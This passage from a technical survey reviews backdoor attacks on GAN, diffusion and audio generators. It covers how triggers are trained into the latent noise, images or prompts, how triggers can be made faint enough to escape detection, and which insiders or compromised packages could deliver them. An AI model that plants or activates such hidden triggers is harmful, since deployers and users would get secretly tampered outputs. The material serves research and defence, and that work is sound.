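| | ReD | 0.042 | 36.466 | 2.629 | 2.055 |
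| | ReX | 0.509 | 35.776 | 2.616 | 0.0001 |
| DCGAN, CIFAR10 | Clean | – | 51.425 | 5.081 | 0 |
| | TrAIL | 2.261 | 53.561 | 5.117 | – |
| | ReD | 0.0029 | 51.524 | 5.094 | 1.313 |
| | ReX | 0.0030 | 51.625 | 5.054 | 0.0028 |

All nine attacks produced a close copy of the devil's face. Even the largest distance, 2.261, amounts to a typical error of only about 0.03 for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR10 picture, where the full range from dark to bright is one or two units. The VAE result for TrAIL is worse, at about 0.05 per pixel.

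Ordinary image quality hardly changed. The digit generator's FID improved slightly under ReD and ReX, but a difference of 0.6 may well be chance, since there is no reason to think a backdoor makes digits better. TrAIL's FID on CIFAR10 was about two points worse than the clean model's. Some of that gap could be normal variation between training runs, because TrAIL trains a new generator from scratch.

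ReX generally changed ordinary outputs much less than ReD did, as expected, since it leaves the original weights unchanged. The size of its advantage on MNIST is uncertain because Rawat and colleagues report the change as 0.005 in one table and 0.0839 in another, for what appears to be the same experiment. If the higher figure is right, ReX did only slightly better than ReD, whose change was 0.11.

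The VAE result suggests that an attacker doesn't need an especially large network. The VAE's decoder held the backdoor with about 195,000 parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights), compared with more than 2.3 million for a DCGAN. But each attack in this table stored only one picture.

### Where the attacker puts the trigger

The five triggers in those attacks were ordinary draws. Rawat and colleagues repeated the DCGAN experiments with two other triggers, one with all 100 coordinates set to 0 and one with all 100 set to 100. Each cell below gives the distance from the target, followed by the FID of ordinary outputs in brackets.

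| Data and method | Ordinary draw | All zeros | All 100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, TrAIL | 0.156 (7.9) | 3.458 (277.5) | 1.719 (7.0) |
| MNIST, ReD | 0.008 (7.0) | 0.0056 (7.1) | 0.034 (7.2) |
| MNIST, ReX | 0.407 (7.0) | 0.199 (7.0) | 0.294 (7.1) |
| CIFAR10, TrAIL | 2.261 (53.6) | 256.76 (62.2) | 4.494 (51.8) |
| CIFAR10, ReD | 0.0030 (51.5) | 0.0033 (56.0) | 0.0055 (52.8) |
| CIFAR10, ReX | 0.0029 (51.6) | 0.0029 (51.6) | 0.0030 (52.7) |

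With the all-zero trigger, TrAIL failed to reproduce the devil's face properly on CIFAR10 and ruined the ordinary digits on MNIST. Rawat and colleagues report that they could not find a λ that gave a reasonable compromise. They also count the trigger of 100s as a failure for TrAIL, which seems harsh. The distances were larger than for an ordinary draw, but the quality of ordinary outputs was fine, and the MNIST distance of 1.719 is lower than the 1.996 they accepted for the VAE.

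Geometry may explain why the all-zero trigger was harder. A draw of 100 standard normal numbers nearly always has a length close to 10, so ordinary latent inputs are about 10 from the all-zero vector, while they are typically about 14 from each other. A generator with its trigger at the origin therefore has less distance over which to change from the target to normal outputs, and it must do so in every direction. The vector of 100s has a length of 1,000, which puts it far from any input a user will draw.

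ReD and ReX worked with all three placements, so an attacker who uses them can choose the trigger to suit the control they expect to have. ReX was less sensitive to placement than ReD. With zeros on CIFAR10, ReD's average change in ordinary outputs rose from 1.3 to 5.9 and its FID worsened by more than four points, although Rawat and colleagues describe its FID as undegraded.

The placement largely settles what the attacker needs after the victim has deployed the model.

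If the trigger vector is **an ordinary draw** from the usual latent distribution, the attacker has the most ways to supply it. Someone with full control over the latent input can enter the vector directly. Because a pseudorandom number generator made the vector, some seed will reproduce it on the same software, so an attacker who can set or predict the seed may need nothing else. A check for strange values would pass the vector because it looks like any other latent input.

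**The all-zero vector** is the point where a normal distribution has its highest density, yet users almost never draw anything close to it. The chance that an ordinary draw lands within a distance of 1 is about 2 in 10^80. No seed can be expected to give 100 exact zeros in a row, so this trigger in effect requires full control over the latent input. Another drawback for the attacker is that the devil's face could appear by accident if a developer enters a vector of zeros as a quick test or a bug leaves the latent input blank.

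No seed can produce **the vector of 100s**, because standard methods of generating normal random numbers never go beyond about 10. The attacker must therefore be able to supply latent values directly, unless the backdoor also responds to a less extreme input. A program could easily catch the vector by rejecting any latent input with a coordinate above 10.

It is less clear how closely the attacker must reproduce an ordinary-draw trigger. Rawat and colleagues show pictures made from latent inputs on either side of a trigger, and the output changes rapidly from digits to the devil's face and back. They don't say how wide the region that produces the target is. If an attacker got 90 of the 100 coordinates right and left the other ten to chance, the latent input would typically be about 4.5 from the trigger. That is much closer than an ordinary draw, but it may still be too far to produce the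 target.

### Faces and piano music

Rawat and colleagues also attacked two larger models, since most companies would not need to download a generator of handwritten digits. In StyleGAN, a first network turns the latent input into an intermediate vector of 512 numbers. The model copies this vector to 18 places in a second network, which draws the face. Earlier research had shown that the second network can draw many things besides faces if each of the 18 places receives a different vector. The clean model could therefore already produce a strange picture, and the attacker only had to connect that ability to a trigger.

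The researchers first found 18 vectors that made the second network draw a stop sign. They then replaced the copying step with a trained layer that outputs those vectors when the input is the trigger and the usual copies otherwise. The trigger was 512 numbers drawn at random from a standard normal distribution.

The new layer added 4.7 million parameters to a model of 26.2 million, an increase of about 18%, which the researchers considered substantial but not enough to raise immediate alarm. Both steps fitted into the single GPU-day mentioned earlier. Across 10,000 ordinary draws, pixels changed by just over 2% on average. The stop sign was easy to recognise but had visible flaws in the middle and in the background. The same flaws appeared when the researchers fed in the 18 vectors directly, so they came from limits on what the face network can draw. A target that depends on fine detail,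 such as a readable document, might well be harder to hide this way.

The other large model was WaveGAN, which generates sound. The researchers took a version that makes one-second excerpts of Bach piano music and trained it to produce a drum sound on any of ten triggers. ReD and ReX reproduced the drum about equally well, with distances of 0.430 and 0.421, but ReD changed the piano music far more. The average squared change per clip was 3,028.9 for ReD and 1.4 for ReX. A clip consists of 16,384 numbers, so the typical change per number was about 0.43 for ReD and 0.01 for ReX. If those numbers run from −1 to 1, as is usual for digital sound, a change of 0.43 should be plainly audible to anyone who compares the two versions. A victim who has never heard the clean model can't compare them, though, and the music might still sound like a piano.

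These figures may not hold for the generators people use in 2026. The backdoor attacks in *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* target newer kinds of model, and one of them, UIBDiffusion, uses an almost invisible pattern in an input image as its trigger. The two-term loss also needs changes to work with a diffusion model, which produces a finished picture only after many passes through the network.

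## What can an attacker do with full control of the latent input?

An attacker who can set every number in the latent input can use a trigger that no user would ever draw, such as the vector of 100s in the GAN experiments. The attacker then gets the target on demand, while the activation probability q for everyone else stays close to zero. The best-known attacks on diffusion models rely on this control. Their triggers are less crude, each a pattern spread over hundreds or thousands of numbers in the starting noise.

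With such a pattern, no single number has to look unusual. Suppose the attacker adds 0.5 to 588 of the 3,072 numbers in the starting noise for a CIFAR10-sized picture, which covers a box of 14 by 14 pixels in three colours. A value of 0.8 becomes 1.3, which is still quite ordinary for a normal distribution. But the average over the box is nearly always within about 0.1 of zero in clean noise (starting noise drawn in the usual way), and close to 0.5 in triggered noise, which contains the pattern. A model that produced the target whenever the average passed 0.25 would respond to almost all triggered noise, and to clean noise only about once in 1.5 billion draws.

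### Adding a pattern to the noise

Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, built a backdoor of this kind, called BadDiffusion, by changing how the model mixes images with noise during training. The ordinary mixture at step t is

xₜ = √αₜ · x₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · ε

where x₀ is a training image, ε is noise, and αₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t increases. For some of the training examples, BadDiffusion uses a different mixture:

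x′ₜ = √αₜ · x* + (1 − √αₜ) · r + √(1 − αₜ) · ε

Here x* is the target and r is a training image with the trigger pasted onto it. At the step where √αₜ is 0.6, an ordinary training example is 0.6 parts image and 0.8 parts noise, while a poisoned one is 0.6 parts target, 0.4 parts r and 0.8 parts noise. By the last step the target has faded out, leaving r plus ordinary noise.

For poisoned examples, the loss trains the network to predict ε plus a multiple of r instead of ε alone. During generation, the network therefore removes some of the trigger along with the noise at every step, and the final output is the target. To use the backdoor, the attacker draws ordinary noise, adds the trigger and runs the standard DDPM program.

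In one experiment, Chou and colleagues took a public model trained on CIFAR10 and fine-tuned it for 50 epochs, or passes through the training data, with a stop sign as the trigger and a picture of a hat as the target. When the attack altered 10% of the training examples (the poison rate), the mean squared error between output and target was 0.0043, compared with 0.241 for the clean model. Structural similarity, on which identical images score 1, reached 0.98.

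The paper concludes that a 5% poison rate is enough in most settings. That seems generous, because the similarity scores for the ten pairs of trigger and target ranged from 0.27 to 0.65 at 5%, while at 10% they were all above 0.9.

Ordinary images from the hat model had an FID of 7.57, better than the original model's 14.83. It is hard to tell what caused the improvement. As a control, the researchers fine-tuned the original model on clean images for 50 epochs and got an FID of about 28.59, which they describe as better than the original, although a higher FID is normally worse.

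How well BadDiffusion works depends on which sampling rule the victim uses. With a stop sign as both trigger and target, the error at a 10% poison rate was 0.0095 under DDPM but 0.128 under DDIM, not far below the clean model's 0.148. Even an attacker with full control of the starting noise would therefore gain very little if the victim had switched to DDIM for speed.

### Blending an image into the noise

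Chen, Song and Li, in *TrojDiff*, mixed the trigger with the noise instead of adding it on top:

triggered noise = (1 − γ) · δ + γ · ε

The trigger δ is an image with values between −1 and 1, and γ (gamma) is the weight of the random noise blended with it. The main experiments used a γ of 0.6 and a picture of Hello Kitty as δ. If the picture has the value 0.5 at some position and the random draw there is −1.2, the blended value is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−1.2) = −0.52.

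Blending also shrinks the random part, which makes triggered noise very different from clean noise. A clean draw of 3,072 numbers nearly always has a vector length close to 55. With γ at 0.6, triggered noise typically has a length of about 40 or less. The chance that a clean draw is that short is below one in 10^100, so a victim who draws noise normally will almost certainly never hit this trigger by chance.

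Chen and colleagues tried several kinds of target on CIFAR10. In one attack, triggered noise was meant to produce horses, which the clean model could already generate. Each training batch reused its horse pictures as poisoned examples, so about one example in eleven carried the trigger. An image classifier put the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produced the target, at 90.1%. It recognised 90.0% of real horse photographs, so the attack did about as well as this test could show. Images generated without the trigger had an FID of 4.74, compared with 4.60 for a clean model given the same amount of extra training. When the target was a handwritten 8, which the clean model had never seen, the success rate was 99.3%.

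The choice of γ is a compromise. At 0.9 the trigger is faint, and success on horses fell to 83.4% with DDPM and 79.1% with DDIM. At 0.3 so little randomness is left that traces of the trigger appeared in the finished pictures. Even at 0.9, triggered noise has a length of about 50 instead of 55, which a simple measurement could detect. The network therefore had enough information to tell triggered noise from ordinary noise but did not learn to use all of it.

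TrojDiff requires more than control of the latent input. Its attacker also runs an altered sampling program, which corrects for the trigger at every step. (A variant uses a white patch as the trigger, and so needs control of only some coordinates.)

### Why a network learns patterns in its noise

*Noise in Diffusion Models Is a Learnable Input* (Deng, Ye and Guo, 2026) explains why a diffusion network responds to patterns in the noise, even though the noise is there to hide the image during training. Training rewards the network for working out the noise in a mixture of image and noise. The network can do this by recognising the image, since whatever is left must be noise, or by recognising the noise directly if it has a regular structure.

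To isolate the second route, the researchers replaced the training images with fresh random numbers, so the networks had nothing to learn about images. If the noise is also truly random, no predictor can achieve an average error below about 0.184, and the trained networks reached 0.187. The researchers then trained networks on noise from simple number generators whose successive values are related. These networks could get below 0.184 on noise from the same source, but they did worse than that limit on ordinary noise because they had come to depend on the relationship between values.

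Another test shuffled the structured noise before training, which changed only the arrangement of the values. Most of the advantage disappeared, so the networks had mainly been using that arrangement. A backdoor trigger can also depend on arrangement, so a victim who checks only the overall spread of values could miss it.

Models trained on structured noise also generated poor pictures from ordinary starting noise and better ones when the starting noise came from the source used in training. Deng and colleagues interpret TrojDiff's trigger as a deliberate version of this effect, in which training repeatedly pairs the pattern with the target, so the pattern becomes a cue for it. That is plausible, but they didn't train any backdoored models, and their experiments used small networks on MNIST and CIFAR10. Larger models might pick up weaker patterns.

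### Extending the attack to other samplers and models

*VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023) explains why BadDiffusion does badly with deterministic samplers such as DDIM. These samplers apply the network's prediction at half the strength used by samplers that add fresh noise at each step, so the prediction has to contain twice as much of the trigger to remove the same amount. The VillanDiffusion loss includes a setting for this, and BadDiffusion is the special case for samplers that add fresh noise.

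The attacker therefore chooses during training which type of sampler to target, and doesn't need to change the victim's sampling program. The method also covers models with different noise schedules and latent diffusion models, which, like Stable Diffusion, work on compressed images. In tests on CIFAR10 with the hat as target, a poison rate of about 10% was enough for the attack to succeed across a range of samplers. At poison rates up to 70%, ordinary images had a better FID than the clean model's. The attack was harder at higher resolution. On 256-pixel photographs of faces, it worked at a 20% poison rate, but FID worsened by between 25% and 85%.

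VillanDiffusion can also put the trigger in a text prompt. It fine-tunes Stable Diffusion to produce the target whenever a caption ends with a chosen word, such as "mignneko". An attacker who uses this version doesn't need to influence the noise.

### Fainter triggers

A stop sign or Hello Kitty trigger is easy to see in a poisoned training image, and defenders have methods for reconstructing such triggers from a suspicious model. Later attacks therefore used much fainter triggers.

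*UIBDiffusion* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses a universal adversarial perturbation as its trigger. This is a single faint pattern, borrowed from attacks on image classifiers, that makes a classifier mislabel most images it is added to. The researchers trained a small network to produce the pattern. On CIFAR10 images, it changed no value by more than 0.04, compared with 0.47 for earlier triggers. They report an attack success rate of 100% at a 5% poison rate, against 56% for VillanDiffusion, with ordinary images of about the same quality as a clean model's.

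In *TooBad*, Truong and Le (2026) searched for a trigger that already pushed the clean diffusion model's output towards the target before they planted the backdoor, so fine-tuning had less to change. They limited the trigger to altering at most 20% of the numbers in the noise, each by no more than 0.15. The search took about five minutes, and 50 epochs of fine-tuning took about two hours.

They also ran the two earlier attacks for comparison. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR10, with a hat as the target.

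| Poison rate | VillanDiffusion | UIBDiffusion | TooBad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0% | 0% | 68% |
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| 5% | 38% | 16% | 98% |
| 10% | 96% | 74% | 99% |

At a 1% poison rate, TooBad needs only 500 poisoned examples out of CIFAR10's 50,000. Truong and Le also report that it had the best FID of the three attacks. Their 16% result for UIBDiffusion is puzzling because Han and colleagues found 100% at the same poison rate. Truong and Le write that they followed the original settings when generating the trigger. Differences in training or in the definition of success could explain the gap, but neither figure is strong evidence until someone resolves it.

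A low poison rate is a modest advance that mostly saves time and does less damage to ordinary images. Truong and Le argue that attackers can usually poison only a small part of the training data. But all these attacks also alter the training procedure, so the attacker is normally the one doing the training and can use as many poisoned examples as they like.

Making the trigger fainter also has a cost, which a short calculation shows. Triggered noise in TooBad is clean noise plus a fixed pattern δ. Measured along the direction of δ, clean noise follows a standard normal distribution, and triggered noise follows the same distribution shifted by the length of δ, written ‖δ‖. In every other direction they are identical. However clever the network is, it cannot separate them better than a cut-off along that one direction would (statisticians call this result the Neyman–Pearson lemma). If the attack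 success rate is s, then the activation probability for ordinary users must satisfy

q ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(s) − ‖δ‖)

For the box at the start of this section, ‖δ‖ is about 12, and q can be as low as 4 in 10^24 with a 98% success rate. TooBad's limits allow 614 numbers to change by 0.15 each, so ‖δ‖ is at most 3.7. For the same success rate, q must be at least 4.8%, which means about one ordinary picture in twenty would be the hat. A victim who looked at 50 pictures would probably notice.

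This is difficult to reconcile with the good FID that Truong and Le report. Their trigger may have been stronger than the stated settings imply, or hats may have appeared in ordinary use. The same question arises for UIBDiffusion, whose trigger has a length of 1.80 on CIFAR10 images. If the pattern in the noise had been equally short, most ordinary pictures would have shown the target, but they didn't. Han and colleagues measured that length on poisoned images, so the pattern they added to the noise was presumably stronger.

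The constraint loosens as the latent input gets larger, because small changes to more numbers add up to a longer pattern. With 12,288 numbers, a plausible size for a compressed face image, TooBad's limits allow a pattern of length about 7.4. The minimum q at 98% success is then about one in 27 million.

A faint trigger δ is harder to notice, but delivering it is just as difficult. The victim's software draws fresh noise for each picture and does not add δ, so an attacker who wants the target on demand still needs a person or a program to add it before generation starts.

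### Who could insert the trigger?

The published threat models mostly cover how the backdoor gets into the model and include little about how the trigger gets into the noise. In BadDiffusion's scenario, a user downloads a model, checks its image quality and accepts it. In TrojDiff's, the user runs the ordinary sampling program, unaware that the attacker "can activate the stealthy Trojan", but this user's noise would never contain the trigger. Truong and Le list malicious publishers, insiders and companies that fine-tune models for others. Any of them could plant a backdoor, but a publisher has no contact with the model after someone downloads it.

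The earlier objection holds for an attacker who only uploads a model, because that attacker cannot access the noise on a victim's machine. The victim could run a TrojDiff model for years and never see the target. Other deployments, however, give someone access to the noise.

An insider, such as an engineer who maintains a company's image generator, can take full control of the latent input by changing the line of code that draws the noise. A company that fine-tunes a model and also hosts it can do the same.

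A customer could also have this control if the service accepts starting noise and not just a prompt. Some image-generation software lets the caller pass in this noise as an array of numbers, usually to reproduce or vary an earlier picture.

Image repair is a more common way for an attacker to control the input. Diffusion models can fill in missing parts of a damaged picture, and this task requires a picture from outside the system. Chou and colleagues tested their backdoored model on pictures with blur, missing lines or a missing box. It repaired ordinary pictures but produced the target when the picture contained the trigger. Anyone who can submit a picture can therefore activate the backdoor without access to the victim's computer. This extends the threat to input images, but it doesn't show that attackers can control the random noise used in ordinary generation.

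The last possibility is compromised code, such as the malicious Python packages described earlier. The code would only have to add a stored pattern to each draw, and a pattern of 3,072 numbers takes about 12 kilobytes. A reviewer might not find this suspicious, because developers have legitimate reasons to alter noise. For example, Deng and colleagues describe a video model that gives neighbouring frames related noise, which improved its video quality considerably. TrojDiff would be harder to hide, since it also changes every later sampling step.

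The objection is a fair criticism of the papers, which demonstrate control of the noise only on the researchers' own machines, but it is too broad as a claim about all victims. How many real services are exposed is unknown and depends mostly on how many accept noise or pictures from outside.

### Why not do the harm directly?

An attacker who fully controls the latent input may have easier options, in which case a backdoor triggered by that input seems to offer little gain for the effort. An insider or malicious package that can alter the latent input can often replace the finished image too. A customer who wants an offensive image can draw one or get one from another program. If the model accepts prompts, a trigger word is much easier to deliver than a pattern in thousands of numbers.

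An attack that requires full control of the latent input makes more sense when the attacker can write the input but not the output, and when it matters that the picture came from the victim's model. Suppose a company sells access to an image generator, and a customer who can supply the noise gets it to produce something illegal. The picture is in the company's own logs and may carry its watermark. If the model is public, the customer can also publish the noise so that anyone can reproduce the picture. The company could dismiss an edited picture as a fake, but not this one. It could reply that the customer had rigged the input, which would be convincing if a Hello Kitty trigger were visible in the noise but harder to prove if the trigger were faint.

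The backdoor can also go undetected in an audit that would expose a swapped file. A careful company might store the latent input for every picture and occasionally regenerate a few pictures to check that the files match. This would catch a picture that an insider had pasted in, but one that the model made from triggered noise would pass, provided the company also stored any later random draws. The company would have to examine the noise to find the problem.

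These advantages matter most when the pictures become training data, a danger that Chen and colleagues also raise. Chou and colleagues warn that a backdoored generator could fill training sets with biased or adversarial examples. In the horse attack, suppose a company generates 100,000 pictures in ten equally common categories, and an insider adds the trigger to a tenth of the draws. If each triggered draw gives a horse, the share of horses rises from 10% to 19%. Each picture is good on its own, so checking them individually would reveal nothing, and the downstream model would learn from the skewed set. The insider could produce the same imbalance by adding horse photographs from elsewhere, but those files would not match what the model makes from the stored noise.

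## How much does control of a few latent coordinates achieve?

Sometimes an attacker needs to set only one number. In Salem and colleagues' GANs, setting one value in the noise vector to −100 activates the backdoor. The other values stay random, so each new draw gives a different example of the target.

Their training method uses two discriminators. The first, D, compares the generator's ordinary outputs with the real training images. The second, D_bd, compares its outputs on triggered noise with images of the kind the attacker wants. Training adjusts the generator G to fool both, by maximising the average of

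½ · log D(G(z)) + ½ · log D_bd(G(z*))

where z is ordinary noise and z* is the same kind of noise with the last value set to −100.

Salem and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and celebrity faces (CelebA). They first chose targets that the GAN already produced, namely the digits 0 to 4, pictures of cars, birds and planes, and female faces. Without the trigger, the backdoored GANs' images had FIDs of 4.4, 8.7 and 5.5, all within about 2% of a clean GAN's. Triggered images scored somewhat worse than a clean GAN's images of the same kind, but were still comparable. The method also worked when the target was a single picture, which the GAN copied almost perfectly, and when a CIFAR-10 GAN had to produce handwritten digits.

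An attacker who controls that one number could therefore fill a dataset with female faces, each of which looks genuine. But Rawat and colleagues point out that the training needs the full training data and considerable skill, and that it doesn't suit models somebody else has already trained. When they applied the method to their own digit generator, ordinary images had an FID of 9.7, compared with 7.7 for the clean version and 7.0 for ReD.

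One extreme coordinate can outweigh all the others. Suppose the latent input has 100 coordinates, and a unit in the first layer multiplies each by 0.2 and adds up the results. The 99 random coordinates together typically contribute about 2 in either direction, while setting the remaining coordinate to −100 contributes −20. Later layers can easily detect such a large shift. A value of −5 would contribute only −1, which is too small to distinguish from the random contributions unless training gives that coordinate a much larger weight.

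The attacker must choose the coordinate before releasing the model, and it has to be one they will control later. If an online service has sliders for only the first ten coordinates, a trigger in the last coordinate of the latent vector is useless. The service would probably also limit each slider to a range such as −3 to 3, which rules out a trigger value of −100.

### How extreme should the value be?

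Suppose the generator produces the target whenever the first latent coordinate is above a threshold t. For a standard normal draw, the chance of this is about 0.00135 when t is 3 and 0.0000003 when t is 5. A higher threshold makes accidental activation rarer, but it also makes the attacker's value more unusual. The last column of this table gives the share of ordinary 100-coordinate latent inputs that contain at least one value above t or below −t.

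| Threshold t | Chance of a target per ordinary image | Expected targets in 100,000 images | Ordinary inputs with a value that extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 2,275 | 99% |
| 3 | 1 in 741 | 135 | 24% |
| 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 3 | 0.6% |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.03 | 0.006% |
| 6 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.0001 | 0.00002% |

With t at 3, the attacker's value is unremarkable, but a company that makes 100,000 images will see the target about 135 times. With t at 5, the company will probably never see the target, but it could reject every latent input with a value beyond 5 and lose only about one ordinary input in 17,000. Extreme values are easier to hide in a larger latent input. Nearly 1% of ordinary Stable Diffusion latent inputs, which have 16,384 coordinates, contain a value beyond 5.

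The generator will probably also produce half-formed targets just below the threshold. If the output starts to change at 4.5 and the target is complete at 5, ordinary users will see a half-formed target about 11 times as often as a complete one.

In principle, the attacker could avoid the trade-off by using a narrow band of ordinary values instead of a threshold. To make accidental activation as rare as it is with a threshold of t = 5, a band around 1 would have to be about a millionth wide. The generator would have to switch to the target and back within that band, and normal training probably can't produce such an abrupt change.

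Controlling several coordinates is more practical. If the generator produces the target only when five particular coordinates are all above 2, the chance that an ordinary image is the target falls to about one in 164 million. None of the five values looks odd, since an ordinary latent input with 100 coordinates has four or five values beyond 2 in either direction. An attacker who controls only four of the five needs about 44 images on average before the fifth exceeds 2 by chance. The same arithmetic applies to the earlier example with 40 signs.

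### Fifty coordinates at zero

To test the half-zero trigger, Rawat and colleagues trained their digit generator to produce the devil's face for every input whose first 50 coordinates were exactly 0, whatever the other 50 were.

This was harder than tying the face to a single vector. The average squared distance from the target was 7.8 for ReD and 22.7 for ReX, compared with 0.008 and 0.407 for single triggers. The larger distances correspond to typical errors of about 0.10 and 0.17 per pixel, so the copies were visibly imperfect, though still far closer to the devil's face than anything the clean generator makes. Ordinary digits also changed more than with a single trigger, by an average squared distance of 1.7 for ReD and 0.5 for ReX.

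A second experiment targeted a whole family of pictures, an inverted version of Fashion-MNIST that shows small grey pictures of clothing on a white background. The researchers first trained a separate GAN to draw these pictures from 50 random numbers. They then trained the digit generator so that, when the first 50 coordinates of its input were 0, it would draw the same picture as the clothing GAN given the last 50.

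| Measure | ReD | ReX | Separate clothing GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID of triggered clothing pictures | 0.974 | 3.665 | 0.412 |
| Average squared change in ordinary digits | 17.3 | 0.9 | – |

ReD produced better images of clothes than ReX, but it changed the ordinary digits about 20 times as much. Rawat and colleagues suggest that ReX struggled because its new units have to learn the difference between digits and clothing. That fits ReX's design, since the original weights still produce a digit that the new units must cancel.

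The first 50 coordinates of the latent input switch the backdoor on, and the last 50 determine which garment appears. An attacker who controls only the first 50 gets a random garment, and needs control of all 100 to choose one.

A user is extremely unlikely to activate this trigger by chance, since the probability that the first 50 coordinates of an ordinary draw come within a distance of 1 of it is about one in 10^33. But zero is a natural default for a slider. If a service happened to offer sliders for these 50 coordinates and started them all at zero, every customer who left them alone would get the target.

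### Patches in diffusion noise

In a diffusion model, the attacker can put the trigger in a small block of the starting noise. Chen and colleagues used a white square in the bottom right corner, 10% of the size of the image. If that means side length, the patch on a CIFAR-10 picture is about 3 by 3 pixels, or 27 of the 3,072 numbers in the noise. Each number in the patch is 0.9 plus a tenth of an ordinary random draw, and the attacker leaves the rest of the noise unchanged.

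The table compares attack success rates for the patch with those for the blended Hello Kitty picture.

| Model and target | DDPM, blended | DDPM, patch | DDIM, blended | DDIM, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, horses | 90.1% | 79.3% | 87.3% | 81.5% |
| CelebA, one category of faces | 96.9% | 92.4% | 95.4% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10, handwritten 8 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 97.6% | 98.7% |
| CelebA, handwritten 8 | 99.2% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 99.4% |

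The patch was less reliable when the target was something the model already made, but slightly better when the target was a handwritten 8. Controlling a small block of the noise therefore achieved nearly as much as controlling all of it, though the attacker still had to run the altered sampling program.

The patch is also much harder to detect than the Hello Kitty trigger, which noticeably changes the distribution of the noise, as *DisDet* (2024) also reports. A patch of 27 numbers raises the average of all 3,072 by only about 0.008, while chance alone typically moves it by 0.018. The individual values are ordinary too, since most lie between 0.7 and 1.1, where about 11% of normal draws fall. The chance that 27 particular draws all fall in that range is only about one in 2 × 10^26, so the attacker need not worry about accidental activation as long as the network responds only to the whole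 patch.

More exact control of the patch made the attack less effective. When Chen and colleagues removed the patch's remaining randomness by making all its values identical, the share of outputs that resembled real handwritten 8s fell from 75% to 40% with DDPM on the CIFAR-10 model. A grey patch also appeared in the corner of the finished images. They say this happened because the model cannot turn fixed values into varied images.

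### Does a smaller trigger still work?

In an appendix, Chen and colleagues varied the size of the patch and found that size 1, presumably a single pixel, did much worse than larger ones. They think the network could not distinguish such a small trigger from ordinary noise. Yet all three colour values of the pixel lie between 0.7 and 1.1 in about 87% of triggered inputs, compared with about 0.1% of clean inputs. The network did not learn to use this difference, as with the faint Hello Kitty trigger. The GAN's single value of −100 was far easier to learn because it was so extreme.

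Chou and colleagues tested five trigger sizes on CIFAR-10. The table shows the structural similarity between the output and the target. The second column is the number of values in the square that contains the trigger.

| Side in pixels | Numbers in the square | Grey box, shoe target | Grey box, hat target | Stop sign, shoe target | Stop sign, hat target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 972 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
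| 14 | 588 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 11 | 363 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 192 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 48 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

The largest grey box clearly worked best and the smallest worst. The stop sign showed no such trend, and its best result with the shoe came at 8 pixels. The scores at 14 pixels are close to those from the main experiments with a 5% poison rate. The attack was unreliable at that rate, and the small triggers might have done much better at a higher one.

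These experiments measure how well an attacker can do after designing the backdoor around a small trigger, and they appear to use a newly trained model for each trigger size. None of them tests what happens when the model is fixed and the attacker controls only part of its trigger. Truong and Le come close in one respect, because their method caps the number of values the trigger may change. At each step of the search, it keeps the largest changes and sets the rest to zero. But the cap is meant to hide the trigger, and the method chooses which values to change, whereas a real attacker might have to use whichever ones a service exposes.

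A researcher could easily run the missing experiment by taking the generator with the half-zero trigger, setting 10, 20, 30 or 40 of the 50 coordinates to zero, leaving the others random and counting how often the devil's face appears. With 40 set correctly, the latent input would typically be at a distance of about 3 from the nearest trigger, compared with 7 for an ordinary draw. We don't know whether that is close enough to produce the face. Partial control is useful to many more attackers if the success rate rises smoothly with the number of correct coordinates than if it stays near zero until the last few are right.

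### Influence through pictures

Many tools accept a picture from the user, which gives the user some influence over the model's input even without control of the noise. Salem and colleagues also backdoored autoencoders, which encode a picture as a latent vector and then decode it. Their trigger was a coloured square in a corner that covered 2% to 5% of the picture. The encoder carries the trigger into the latent vector, so the attacker doesn't need to change the vector directly. One backdoor made the autoencoder output the inverse of the submitted picture. On celebrity faces, the mean squared error was 0.0036 for the inverted pictures and 0.0031 for ordinary ones, so the autoencoder produced inverted pictures about as accurately as ordinary ones.

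A common kind of image-to-image tool mixes the user's picture with fresh noise, then denoises the mixture. If the mixture is 0.6 parts picture and 0.8 parts noise, changing a pixel from black (−1) to white (1) raises the corresponding starting value by 1.2. The user can therefore shift every coordinate but can't set any of them exactly. This is enough control for a trigger that covers a large block, because the noise mostly averages out. Over a box of 14 by 14 pixels in three colours, it changes the average by only about 0.03, which is too little to hide a white patch.

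*Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (2024) studies diffusion models that clean tampered pictures before a classifier processes them. Here too, attacks with larger triggers succeeded more often. The paper attributes this to larger triggers being harder for the diffusion process to remove.

In inpainting, the image repair described earlier, the user controls the visible part of the picture, so a trigger there can work even though the tool samples the noise for the missing part. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models* (2024) applies this idea to text-guided inpainting with a trigger too faint to see, and the target appears regardless of the text prompt.

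*Gungnir* (2025) uses the artistic style of the input picture as the trigger, instead of a pattern. An attacker can supply this very easily, but an innocent user who uploads a picture in the same style could also set off the backdoor. How often that happens would depend on how popular the style is.

### Labels and prompts

Some generators take a label, such as the digit to draw, as well as noise. Rawat and colleagues note that these models can learn entirely separate kinds of output for different labels, though normal training isn't designed to hide any of them. An attacker could train the generator to produce the target when given a label that the documentation doesn't mention. But with only a dozen or so possible labels, a careful user could find the target by trying them all.

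A text prompt allows far more possible secret triggers. If a model recognises 50,000 words, there are 2.5 billion two-word combinations. *TrojanEdit* (2024) describes an earlier attack that used a space character as the trigger, presumably an unusual kind of space, since almost every prompt contains ordinary ones. A customer could type or paste this character without any access to the noise, and someone reading the prompt might not see it. *TrojanEdit* itself studies models that edit a picture according to written instructions, where an attacker can put the trigger in the picture, the text or both.

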